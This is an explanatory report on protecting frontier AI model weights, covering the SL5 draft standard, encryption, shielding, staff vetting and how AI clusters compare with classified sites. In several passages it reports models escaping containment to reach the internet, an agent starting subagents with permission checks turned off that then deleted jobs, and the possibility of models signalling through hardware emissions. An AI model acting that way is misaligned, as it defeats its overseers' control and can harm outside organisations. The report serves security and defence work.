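The cap does little to protect small secrets such as source code, research findings and training methods. At 1 megabit a second, ten megabytes of source code would take 80 seconds to send. A thief could also train an imitation on the model's answers, since the connection can carry 2.7 billion tokens a day at full speed.

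The method works only if the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues say a company otherwise needs other controls.

### Buildings and shielded racks

The draft requires all equipment on the SL5 Network to be in "Red Zones", built to the government's construction rules for compartmented intelligence facilities. Fewer of those rules apply if a company wants to protect only weights and encryption keys than if it also wants to prevent sabotage and the theft of research ideas.

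Every entrance needs an access vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from following another in. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden too.

The draft's rules for cables are stricter than the government's. Classified sites can run an encrypted line without a protected conduit, but the draft requires a protected conduit for all weight enclave traffic leaving a Red Zone, even when it is encrypted. This is reasonable between two buildings on a campus, but taken literally, it would also rule out sending enclave traffic across a country. The draft's overview describes conduits as a measure for nearby connections, so a later version may clarify the requirement.

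Racks that process protected models need their own metal shielding. It must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. The figure comes from an NSA specification for shielded enclosures. The building's walls already provide some shielding, so the rack shielding is a second layer.

This second layer addresses both the usual TEMPEST risk and a new one, that an advanced AI model might be able to deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a hidden message. The draft gives no example of a model doing this, and a receiver would still have to be close enough to pick up the signal.

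Shielding at this level could be expensive. A cluster like the one that pretrained Reflection's Beam would need about 85 such racks, and each rack's openings for power, cooling and network cables would have to block signals. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether a weaker specification would be enough.

### The security chief as accreditor

A government official must accredit a building for compartmented intelligence, but under the SL5 draft standard, a company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits its building.

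The practical case for this is strong. A private company can't get government accreditation simply by requesting it, and contractors who do qualify say the process takes 12 to 18 months. That is too long for a company that wants to reach SL5 within six months. The company's own security chief would also know the site better than a visiting official with hundreds of other systems to review. Agency accreditation doesn't guarantee security either, since DevLAN was accredited and still insecure.

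But the government's own failures are mostly arguments against self-accreditation. The CIA let the unit that ran DevLAN police itself, and only an outside audit showed how incomplete the NSA's reforms after Snowden were.

Letting the site security manager accredit the building is the weaker of the two options. Under the government's rules, that person inspects the construction work and reports violations, and someone else decides whether to approve the site. The draft would allow one person to do both jobs. The other option, the chief security officer, is further from the daily work but still answers to executives who want the cluster running.

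Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether private self-certification provides meaningful security. No direct comparison of self-certified and government-accredited sites appears to be public. Until one is, a company could follow the draft's construction rules but leave final approval to an outsider who can't lose business by refusing it. To test the site itself and not just its paperwork, the company could also ask for the quarterly mock attacks that Nevo proposed, in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems.

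### Commercial encryption in place of Type 1

The draft requires commercial encryptors validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic equipment, rather than Type 1 encryptors. Independent laboratories test products against FIPS 140-3, and Level 3 is the second highest of its four levels. The draft acknowledges that Type 1 is a higher standard and may be preferable if the government is willing to help. It also leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against the assumed attacker.

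This choice is easier to defend than self-accreditation, because the NSA accepts two layers of commercial products for classified traffic. But the NSA also vets those products, whereas a FIPS validation covers only a product's cryptography and doesn't show that the rest of the device can withstand a skilled hacker.

The weaknesses announced in December 2026 expose another problem with the draft's rule for these links, which sets a level of validation but doesn't list algorithms. NIST has long approved P-256, the elliptic curve that some experts now suspect, so two validated encryptors from different manufacturers could both depend on it. A company can fix this fairly cheaply by requiring post-quantum algorithms in both encryptors.

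The draft also limits the damage if an attacker breaks both encryptors, because it keeps bulk transfers of weights off the network. The attacker would mainly get code, research results and conversations. For a company close to automating its research, though, those might be nearly as valuable as the weights.

### Gaps in chips, links and data screening

An accelerator normally works under the control of a host, the ordinary computer that sends it data and programs. An attacker who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from the accelerator's memory. The draft calls for accelerators whose memory the host cannot read. The chip would decrypt incoming data internally and encrypt the results before the host could access them. The chips would also encrypt their traffic with each other and resist physical tampering.

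Current chips don't fully do this. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still rely on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and check code. NVIDIA's and other commercial designs also don't cover physical attacks, which is a serious omission for a data center where technicians handle faulty hardware every day.

A chip that runs only approved operations can still leak weights, because an attacker who controls the host might combine harmless operations, such as copying and adding numbers, in an order that moves the weights into an ordinary output. To counter this, the chip could check the whole sequence of operations, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, a company could merge many small operations into a few large ones that it has verified. This would not require a chipmaker's help, but it would make the company's software more complicated.

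Chipmakers need years to add such features, and customers have to request them before the design is final. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Without them, security would depend more on the guards, locked racks and outbound limit.

The draft leaves open whether encryptors can secure long-distance links against a state attacker. If they can't, training across several sites could become impractical. The draft speculatively suggests that sites doing reinforcement learning might exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

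Data poisoning is probably further from being solved. Outside data has to stay in a separate staging area while software screens it and people review what the software flags. But reliably detecting data designed to corrupt a model is an open research problem.

### Offline training at OpenAI

OpenAI now isolates its frontier training more than it used to, mainly because its own models had escaped. An incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, occurred in July 2026. In August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was separating higher-risk work from the internet, had removed shared services that a model might exploit, and had reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges.

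These changes didn't prevent another escape. A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access on September 2, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. If both dates are right, the pause began 18 days after the escape, and neither report explains the delay.

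By late October, OpenAI had a policy of training its most advanced models without live internet access. IANS reports that the policy will last until safeguards are good enough to justify broader access. OpenAI accepts this restriction even though a model with internet access can learn to browse and use websites. Test attacks that OpenAI arranged on its own systems revealed unknown software vulnerabilities and more configuration errors.

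OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the arrangement. According to EconoTimes's summary, isolated environments and network barriers restrict each model during research, and teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, software alerts the security staff and pauses the work. Another system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the output also stops if that system fails. OpenAI did not claim that the barriers were impenetrable.

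This is still a long way from SL5. Keeping a model in training off the internet does not remove every outside connection from the cluster and the people who run it. The reports don't mention a physical air gap, a cap on outbound data, buildings that meet the intelligence agencies' standard or shielded racks. OpenAI may have security measures that it doesn't publish. But after a safety review, its employees can use a new model that has access to the internet and company systems, whereas the SL5 draft would keep internal use of a protected model on the isolated network as well.

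Another difference is that OpenAI's barriers are meant mainly to contain a model that tries to escape, while the draft is meant chiefly to stop a state from breaking in. The defences overlap, because a low limit on outbound data would hinder an escaping model as much as a spy. But monitoring models' actions may not catch a technician with a portable drive. It is less clear how Anthropic and Google isolate their training, but Anthropic has had similar trouble. IANS reports that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations, including some US government websites, and that the White House then directed AI companies to secure their systems.

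## Limiting access to weights at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

An isolated cluster still has authorised users, and authorised users caused nearly all the known leaks from the government's isolated networks. So an AI company also has to limit which employees can reach the weights. This should be easier for it than for the intelligence agencies, because few people need to read the weights directly.

### Copies and queries

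Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the company's control and train away its safeguards. Query access only lets a person send prompts to the company's machines, which run the model and return answers. The company can record every prompt, limit how many the person sends and revoke the person's access.

Anthropic cut off some contractors from data-labelling vendors in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send queries to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, and for about two weeks the key also gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and ended the access within 90 minutes. Nobody had taken any weights, so the contractors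 kept only the answers they had already received.

A model's answers can still be valuable because a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's summary of a company document, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and makes the rival model better at high-risk tasks. An employee who sends 100 queries a day would need more than three months to do this, but one who runs a large team of AI agents might collect enough transcripts in a day. Query caps therefore need to cover agents as well as people.

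Some work needs more than queries to the model. Thiergart and colleagues list training, tuning, running the model and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal calculations) as examples. In all these cases software reads the weights, so a researcher can submit code, let it run beside the weights and get back measurements without having the file. The people who have to handle the file itself are probably a small group who move checkpoints, manage encryption keys and maintain the storage.

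Weights are well suited to a compartment because people can use a model without having access to its weights. For each unreleased model, a company could keep a long list of people allowed to query it and a very short list of people allowed to access the weights. The government's compartments grew because every new source of intelligence attracted more readers. A new model also attracts more users, but none of them need to be added to the short list.

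Employees' use of unreleased models also needs some control, because these models are often more capable and less restricted than public ones. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that an employee could get such a model to produce information that US law bars from export. Ordinary access logs would not show this, because they record only who opened which file. The article recommends logging employees' prompts and the model's responses.

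### The SL5 draft's five levels for staff

Thiergart and colleagues would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to weight custodians at level 5:

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits; rescreening every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
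| 2 | Much the same as level 1 | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Joint approval rules, notice of travel |
| 5 | Interviews and intensive monitoring; rescreening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the form that applicants for government clearances fill in. Rescreening every 13 months is much more frequent than the government's old six-year reinvestigations, but less frequent than its continuous vetting.

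A Red Zone is a protected area where the isolated network runs. Only level 5 staff may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including level 4 staff and outside technicians, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit, and the company must log what they do. Two authorised people must be in the zone at all times.

This rule makes it hard to keep the number of custodians small. Since terminals on the isolated network must be in Red Zones, a researcher who only sends queries would need either level 5 or an escort for the whole working day. A company that followed the draft literally might have to vet most of its researchers as custodians. It would make more sense to reserve level 5 for rooms that hold weights and let staff at lower levels work unescorted in offices.

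At least one of the two people who approve an operation on weights must be a level 5 custodian. Software can enforce joint approval by waiting for the second person to approve, or the company can split an encryption key between them. Suppose the key is a string of 256 random bits. One person gets a second random string of the same length. The other gets a string with a 0 wherever the first two match and a 1 wherever they differ. Neither person's string alone reveals anything about the key, but the two can be combined to reconstruct it. Splitting the key protects stored weights but not those in a running job.

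Two people can also conspire, so NIST suggests rotating the duty of approval. If two of 20 custodians plan a theft together, they will succeed if the one making the request can choose who approves it. If software picks the approver at random from the other 19, the accomplice has a one in 19 chance of being chosen, and an honest approver may report the attempt.

Honest approvers can also become careless. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that employees' review of commands proposed by its coding agent seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all commands were harmless and reviewers had become less cautious. Custodians who approve dozens of routine transfers a day might also become less cautious, so a company should keep operations on weights rare enough for custodians to consider each request carefully.

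### What the companies disclose

Anthropic gives the most detail about its controls. In May 2025 it reported introducing two-party authorization and limits on outbound data to protect its weights. Its February 2026 report describes ten controls, including a requirement that a second employee approve access to weights. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. People with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and technical controls prevent anyone from saving weights outside the company's security perimeter.

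These controls are part of ASL-3, Anthropic's name for the safeguards on its more capable models. They are meant to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, but not "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes the people who would make requests under the two-party rule. That rule may well stop some of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that its security as a whole protects against this group.

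The August report kept the ten controls and the same exclusions, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop the excluded attackers. It also withheld caveats on six of the controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the two-party rule has exceptions.

The scope of the exclusion is also debatable. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that "insiders" can't reasonably include employees of Amazon or Google, which run Anthropic's models in their data centers. On that reading, the company's safeguards should be able to stop an ordinary dishonest technician at a cloud provider. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The two-party rule alone would not achieve this, because a chief executive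 could put pressure on both approvers.

AI agents complicate access lists further because they can act with an employee's permissions. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's use of AI. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

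Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security practices to measure how much those practices would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon. It had put less work into comparable physical security.

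OpenAI describes similar rules in less detail. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs for unreleased weights. Under separate rules in the framework, only authorised staff may use unreleased models through an interface, with rate limits and monitoring. In a document about its projects with other countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval.

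Nevo criticised the SL2 protection in Google DeepMind's 2025 plan. SL2 does not cover insider threats, but the company may have strengthened the plan since then.

None of the three companies appears to publish how many people can copy its weights, or whether it keeps internal projects in separate compartments. An attacker would learn little from a head count, but it would help customers and officials see whether the list of people with access was growing, as the CIA's compartments did.

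### What a private employer can't do

A private company can ask an applicant the questions on the SF-86 but has fewer ways to check the answers. Government investigators can search criminal, immigration and intelligence records that employers can't see. An applicant who hides a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer might pass a private check even if the government knows about the meeting.

US law also bars most private employers from using polygraph tests. Scientists have long doubted the tests' accuracy, so the loss may be small, but the prospect of a test may lead some applicants to admit things they would otherwise hide.

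The penalties for leaking are weaker too. Someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. Stealing trade secrets is also a crime, but prosecutors must show that the information qualifies as a trade secret, and a company often has to rely on a lawsuit. By the time it sues, a foreign government may already have the weights, and no court can make that government delete them.

Companies also lack a counterintelligence service. Agencies that watch foreign spies may learn that one has approached an employee, while the company sees mainly what happens on its own systems and premises. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must explain the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. A candidate working for a foreign service could therefore find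 out what the investigators know. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these legal duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, according to Just Security.

### Government help and the objections

In early June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help. Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive information it finds while vetting and give the company only a recommendation about access. Congress could also exempt a few sensitive jobs from the California rules.

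Nevo had already proposed that the federal cybersecurity agency and DCSA, the clearance agency, develop screening for AI staff. The rules for nuclear power plants offer a precedent for exceptions to employment law. Nevo also wanted intelligence agencies to warn companies about threats and to speed up clearances for key staff so that those staff could receive classified warnings.

One objection to vetting is that it could become a ban on foreigners. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 figure that Just Security cites, and government clearances normally require citizenship. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person, even one working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide,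 and its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but the episode showed how quickly a government could exclude a large part of a company's research staff.

A proposal in Just Security would avoid this by matching the checks to each employee's access. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also answer questions about travel, contacts and financial ties in certain countries. The strictest vetting would apply to the few who can move raw weights or disable safeguards. The proposal follows the distinction between querying a model and copying its weights, and it would let most foreign researchers keep working.

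Secret recommendations also have drawbacks. An employee might lose a job because of a mistake in a file that neither the employee nor the company can read. Officials could also use their influence over hiring to pressure a company they were in dispute with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. An appeal to someone outside the agency would reduce both dangers, but it would take time, and the clearance system already has long queues.

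### Methods that fit in a conversation

Compartments work less well for research methods than for weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. These exist in code, documents, messages and the memories of many employees. Someone can reveal them in a conversation or a conference talk, or by leaving a screen visible.

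Such methods can be very valuable. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as much computing power to match a competitor. Stealing the newer methods could remove that disadvantage, although the developer could learn some of them from published research.

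RAND identifies 44 ways to steal or leak these insights. The experts it consulted considered the use of human sources highly feasible for attackers at every level of ability.

Despite this, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their defence, because fewer people then know a complete method and it is written down in fewer places. Their proposal has five security levels for insights, with compartments getting stricter from the second level up. The first two levels are mostly good industry practice, and the third adds measures such as formal data classification and an insider-threat program. The top two could require shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help with some of these measures.

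A strict rule about methods would probably hinder research a great deal, because it would affect every researcher who wants to discuss a problem with a colleague, whereas a strict rule about copying weights interrupts only a few custodians. The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty with the design of the bomb, and it let the scientists at Los Alamos discuss their work with each other.

A company can protect its methods at a lower level than its weights, and RAND gives level 2 for methods and level 4 for weights as a possible combination. Protecting the weights at a lower level than the methods wouldn't make sense, because someone with access to the weights can learn some of the methods used to make them.

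## Frontier clusters measured against classified facilities

El Capitan, the weapons laboratories' main supercomputer, is probably the largest isolated machine whose size is public. The biggest AI data center now has more than 30 times El Capitan's computing power. A company that copied the laboratories' security practices would be using them at a larger scale than anyone is publicly known to have tried.

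### Size, cost and speed of construction

The table compares El Capitan with the two largest AI data centers. Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Anthropic uses them.

| | El Capitan | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 44,544 | At least 440,000 by June 2026 | Probably more than a million |
| Computing power, in NVIDIA H100 equivalents | About 44,000 | 1,475,000 | 818,000 |
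| Power for computing hardware | 34.8 megawatts at peak | 1,246 megawatts | 1,037 megawatts |
| Cost | $600 million | $35.8 billion in August 2026, at 946 megawatts | $39.3 billion |
| Construction time | 7 months from first delivery to acceptance, in a hall with new power and cooling | 8 months from land clearing to first cluster | 16 months from land clearing to first seven buildings |
| Hardware cycle | Replaced a machine that ran from 2018 to 2025 | Added a newer chip after about 6 months | Newer chip expected in 2028 |
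| Users | Mostly weapons scientists at three laboratories | Three companies | Anthropic |
| Sites | One | One | One, in a project with several |

The figures for the AI sites are Epoch AI's estimates, taken from pages including *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For El Capitan, the chip count comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, the peak power from the reference page *El Capitan*, and the price from Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Each of its AMD chips has about the same peak speed as an H100 in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI.

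The gap between frontier AI clusters and classified machines has grown quickly. When El Capitan moved to its classified network in March 2025, the largest AI data center had about 200,000 H100 equivalents, four to five times as many as El Capitan. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while Livermore bought one machine of El Capitan's class in 2018 and the next in 2024.

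A single training run seldom uses a whole site, so these ratios overstate the problem somewhat. Reflection AI pretrained Beam on 6,144 GPUs, far fewer than El Capitan has. A developer training at that scale could follow the laboratories' example fairly closely, but the leading companies would need much larger facilities.

### Encrypting a training run across several sites

Epoch AI has projected that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents by around 2027 if past growth continues. Colossus 2 should have about 1.8 million after its next expansion, so one run might need several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that NVIDIA has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart.

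In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. It calculates how the weights should change, exchanges this update with the other sites, and applies the combined result before the next step.

Suppose a company is training a model with one trillion weights across two sites. At two bytes per weight, each update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. To exchange updates in 10 seconds, the link has to carry 1.6 terabits a second in each direction. The fastest NSA-certified encryptors handle 100 gigabits a second, so the company needs 16 at each end. If it puts two manufacturers' encryptors in series, it needs 32 at each end, or 64 in total. A company that can pay for two frontier sites can presumably afford that many encryptors.

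The bandwidth needed grows quickly with a bigger model and less time for each exchange. Epoch AI considered training a model with 72 trillion weights at 23 sites, using 10 gigawatts and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It allowed a quarter of a second for each exchange, so that communication would lengthen training by at most 5%. Neighbouring sites would then need links of 6,000 terabits a second. Epoch AI estimated that the fibre and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, but this estimate didn't include encryption.

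Each end of such a link would need 60,000 encryptors, or 120,000 with two in series. A ring of 23 sites has 46 link ends, so the total with two in series would be about 5.5 million encryptors, compared with 3.7 million GPUs. If the exchange could overlap with the entire training step, which takes about five seconds, the total would fall to under 300,000, and faster encryptors would reduce it further.

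#### Communicating less often

A method called DiLoCo changes the calculation far more. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, then exchanges only the total change with the other sites. In a newer version from Google, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the sites send the model in fragments, one after another, to avoid a burst of traffic. In some of Google's experiments, the sites sent each fragment once every 24 steps.

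The Google team also compressed the updates from 16 bits per weight to 4. For a model with two billion weights, this raised the prediction error by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

If the two sites in the first example take 10 seconds per step and exchange 4-bit updates every 24 steps, they send half a terabyte every 240 seconds. That is about 17 gigabits a second, so each end needs only one encryptor, or two in series.

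Training across separate groups of chips doesn't seem to hurt a model's performance much. Google's two-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, averaged 64.9 on text tests when trained across eight such groups and 64.5 when trained the ordinary way. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites other work in which such methods became more effective as models grew. Google's models were tiny by frontier standards, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone has trained a leading model this way.

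*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo over long optical links. Training could miss about 2% of the exchanges with little harm, which would give staff time to replace a broken encryptor. But the small share of bits that set the scale for groups of values had to arrive intact, because even rare errors in them could ruin a run. Encryptors should help because they discard damaged packets. The 2% figure comes from a model with only 22,000 weights, so it may not hold for a large one.

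#### Why a cheap link may still be unsafe

Using fewer encryptors doesn't make the model much safer. In Google's method, the current weights cross the link one fragment at a time. A thief who broke the encryption could collect a nearly consistent copy of the whole model in one 24-step cycle, which takes four minutes in this example. Each additional site also holds a full copy that someone could steal.

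The SL5 draft's single-facility rule avoids this by keeping large transfers of weights off the network. A courier could easily carry 2 terabytes a day on drives, but the sites would then train separately for 8,640 steps between exchanges instead of 24. Neither Google nor Reddy tested an interval close to that long. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that daily exchanges might suit reinforcement learning better, but the machines that generate attempts would then often use day-old weights.

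Epoch AI expects companies to build single large campuses where they can, and to spread a training run over distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. The risk of theft gives a company that wants isolation another reason to keep a run on one campus, especially since alarmed conduit can link the buildings there.

### Shielding a site of hundreds of megawatts

Livermore's largest machine hall has 48,000 square feet of floor space and 85 megawatts of power for computers, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Description of Facilities and Resources*. DataCenterNews reports that each building at New Carlisle has more than 200,000 square feet. With 18 buildings in operation, the site has at least 75 times as much floor space to protect as the Livermore hall.

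Cooling makes this harder. New Carlisle cools its machines directly with air, which presumably requires large vents, but SCIF rules call for few openings. A building that removes heat through water pipes would be easier to seal, so a company should decide whether it wants isolation before choosing a cooling system.

Shielding only the racks that hold weights would not meet the SL5 draft, which requires shielding around the room as well as the racks. It would also save less than it might seem, because nearly every accelerator holds part of the model during training. At 72 GPUs per rack, the 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 would fill about 6,100 racks, compared with El Capitan's 87 cabinets. The saving would be larger at a site where most machines do less sensitive work.

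Distance could replace some of the shielding. New Carlisle covers 1,200 acres. If the site were square, its centre would be about 1.1 kilometres from the nearest fence, but buildings near the edge would get less protection.

The government has accredited whole data centers as SCIFs for its classified clouds, but their sizes aren't public. No company is publicly known to have shielded every rack of a large training cluster, so there is no good evidence on what the shielding would cost or how much it would interfere with cooling and repairs.

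### Accreditation when the chips change every year

Livermore can accept a slow approval because it keeps its machines for a long time. Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan* quotes El Capitan's system software lead, who expects the operating system to keep the machine running for at least ten years. By contrast, SpaceXAI started its first cluster at Colossus 2 with one generation of NVIDIA chips in October 2025 and had a second cluster running with the next generation by April 2026.

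Waiting also costs an AI company far more. Suppose it has $30 billion of hardware that stays useful for five years. An eight-month wait, like the one for Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, would waste about $4 billion of the hardware's value. The same wait would waste about $57 million of the value of a $600 million machine that lasts seven years.

The company could reduce the delay by getting approval for a repeatable design. An assessor would examine one standard block in detail, including its racks, network, firmware and building, then check later copies only for differences. AI companies already build in large, similar blocks. The first two clusters at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 GPUs each.

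Google's authorized four-rack cloud is a small example of such a design, and the three weapons laboratories share an operating system. But nobody seems to have tried repeatable approval for a block of 100,000 accelerators.

A new chip would still need a fresh review of its firmware and memory protections, which are some of the hardest parts to examine. An attacker who finds a design flaw in one block can also use it against every other block with the same design. The company should keep testing approved blocks.

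### Researchers who aren't US citizens

El Capitan's users normally have to be US citizens because they need government clearances. A frontier developer that adopted this rule could lose a large part of its research staff, but public figures don't give the exact share. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, but that group includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied in other countries. The rule would exclude 35% of leading researchers if half of that group were citizens, and 14% if four-fifths were.

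Even 14% could be a serious loss if it included the few people who understood an important part of the training system. They might also take their knowledge to a competitor with looser rules.

Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Of the two best-known spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was a German refugee and Theodore Hall was an American. The better argument for requiring citizenship is that investigators can more easily check a life spent in the United States. Thiergart and colleagues replace clearances with private vetting but list the screening of non-citizens and staff at foreign offices as an open question.

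A company could keep most foreign researchers by having them develop methods on a smaller open cluster and submit code for other staff to run on the isolated one. This is probably the best tested reply, since Livermore and the classified clouds already divide their work in a similar way.

### Customers outside the isolated site

AI companies earn money by letting outsiders use their models, often on the same hardware that trains them. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* reports that Anthropic uses Project Rainier, the group of data centers that includes New Carlisle, both to train Claude and to run it for users.

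In principle, a company could keep the weights inside an isolated facility and serve everyone through a slow connection. Suppose 100 million customers each receive 2,000 tokens a day. At four bytes per token, their answers need about 74 megabits a second. A connection that fast could also carry out a 2-terabyte model in two and a half days. Capping outbound data therefore protects a model with few internal users but does little for a mass-market product.

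Customers' prompts also make inbound data hard to screen. The SL5 draft's screening rules for outside data cover prompts, but a chatbot user won't wait for a person to review a suspicious one.

A company that trains a model at an isolated site will probably put copies in ordinary data centers when it starts selling the model. A thief can then ignore the isolated site and attack the least secure place that has a copy. If the model goes on sale three months after training, isolation has protected the weights only during training and those three months. That may be worthwhile, because a state would gain more from stealing a model before its competitors can use it, but the building is expensive for such a short period of protection.

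To avoid this, a company could isolate only its strongest models and use them internally. The SL5 draft takes this approach, with each company deciding which models are capable enough to need protection. Customers would get weaker models, perhaps trained partly on the isolated model's answers. A connection of one megabit a second could send out about 80 billion tokens of answers in a month, a small fraction of the 23.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain Beam but plenty for a later stage of training.

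The obstacle is money. A company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on a cluster will want to sell its best model, especially if a rival is selling a similar one. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to be worth more than those sales. That is more plausible for a model that can do most AI research by itself than for one that mainly helps people write code.

No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model in full isolation and then kept it there. Companies have tried only parts of this, such as OpenAI's training without live internet access.

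### Government sites and powers

The government could solve some of these problems by providing the site. It already has guarded land, cleared staff and officials who can accredit buildings. But it doesn't have enough suitable computing halls, at least among those publicly known. Colossus 2 used about 2.15 kilowatts per GPU in June 2026. At that rate, all 85 megawatts in Livermore's largest hall would support about 40,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of the number at Colossus 2. El Capitan already uses much of that power.

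A frontier cluster on government land would therefore need new buildings and a new power supply. Nevo proposes government-owned facilities run with private partners, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, roughly what companies already spend on a single large site. Amazon's plan for 1.3 gigawatts of government computing shows a private company is willing to invest on this scale, though not at a single site.

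Companies could also stay on their own land and accept the government help that the presidential memorandum of June 2026 offers. This would be faster than building a new site and would avoid some of the restrictions on who can work there, but it is too early to judge the results.

Private partners have run government-owned weapons laboratories for decades. The closest test of this arrangement for AI is OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos, which was already trained when it was installed on a machine with only a few thousand accelerators.

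Moving onto a government site could worsen the problem with foreign researchers, because the usual clearance rules would probably apply. It would also give officials more influence over the company, because they would decide who can enter the building.
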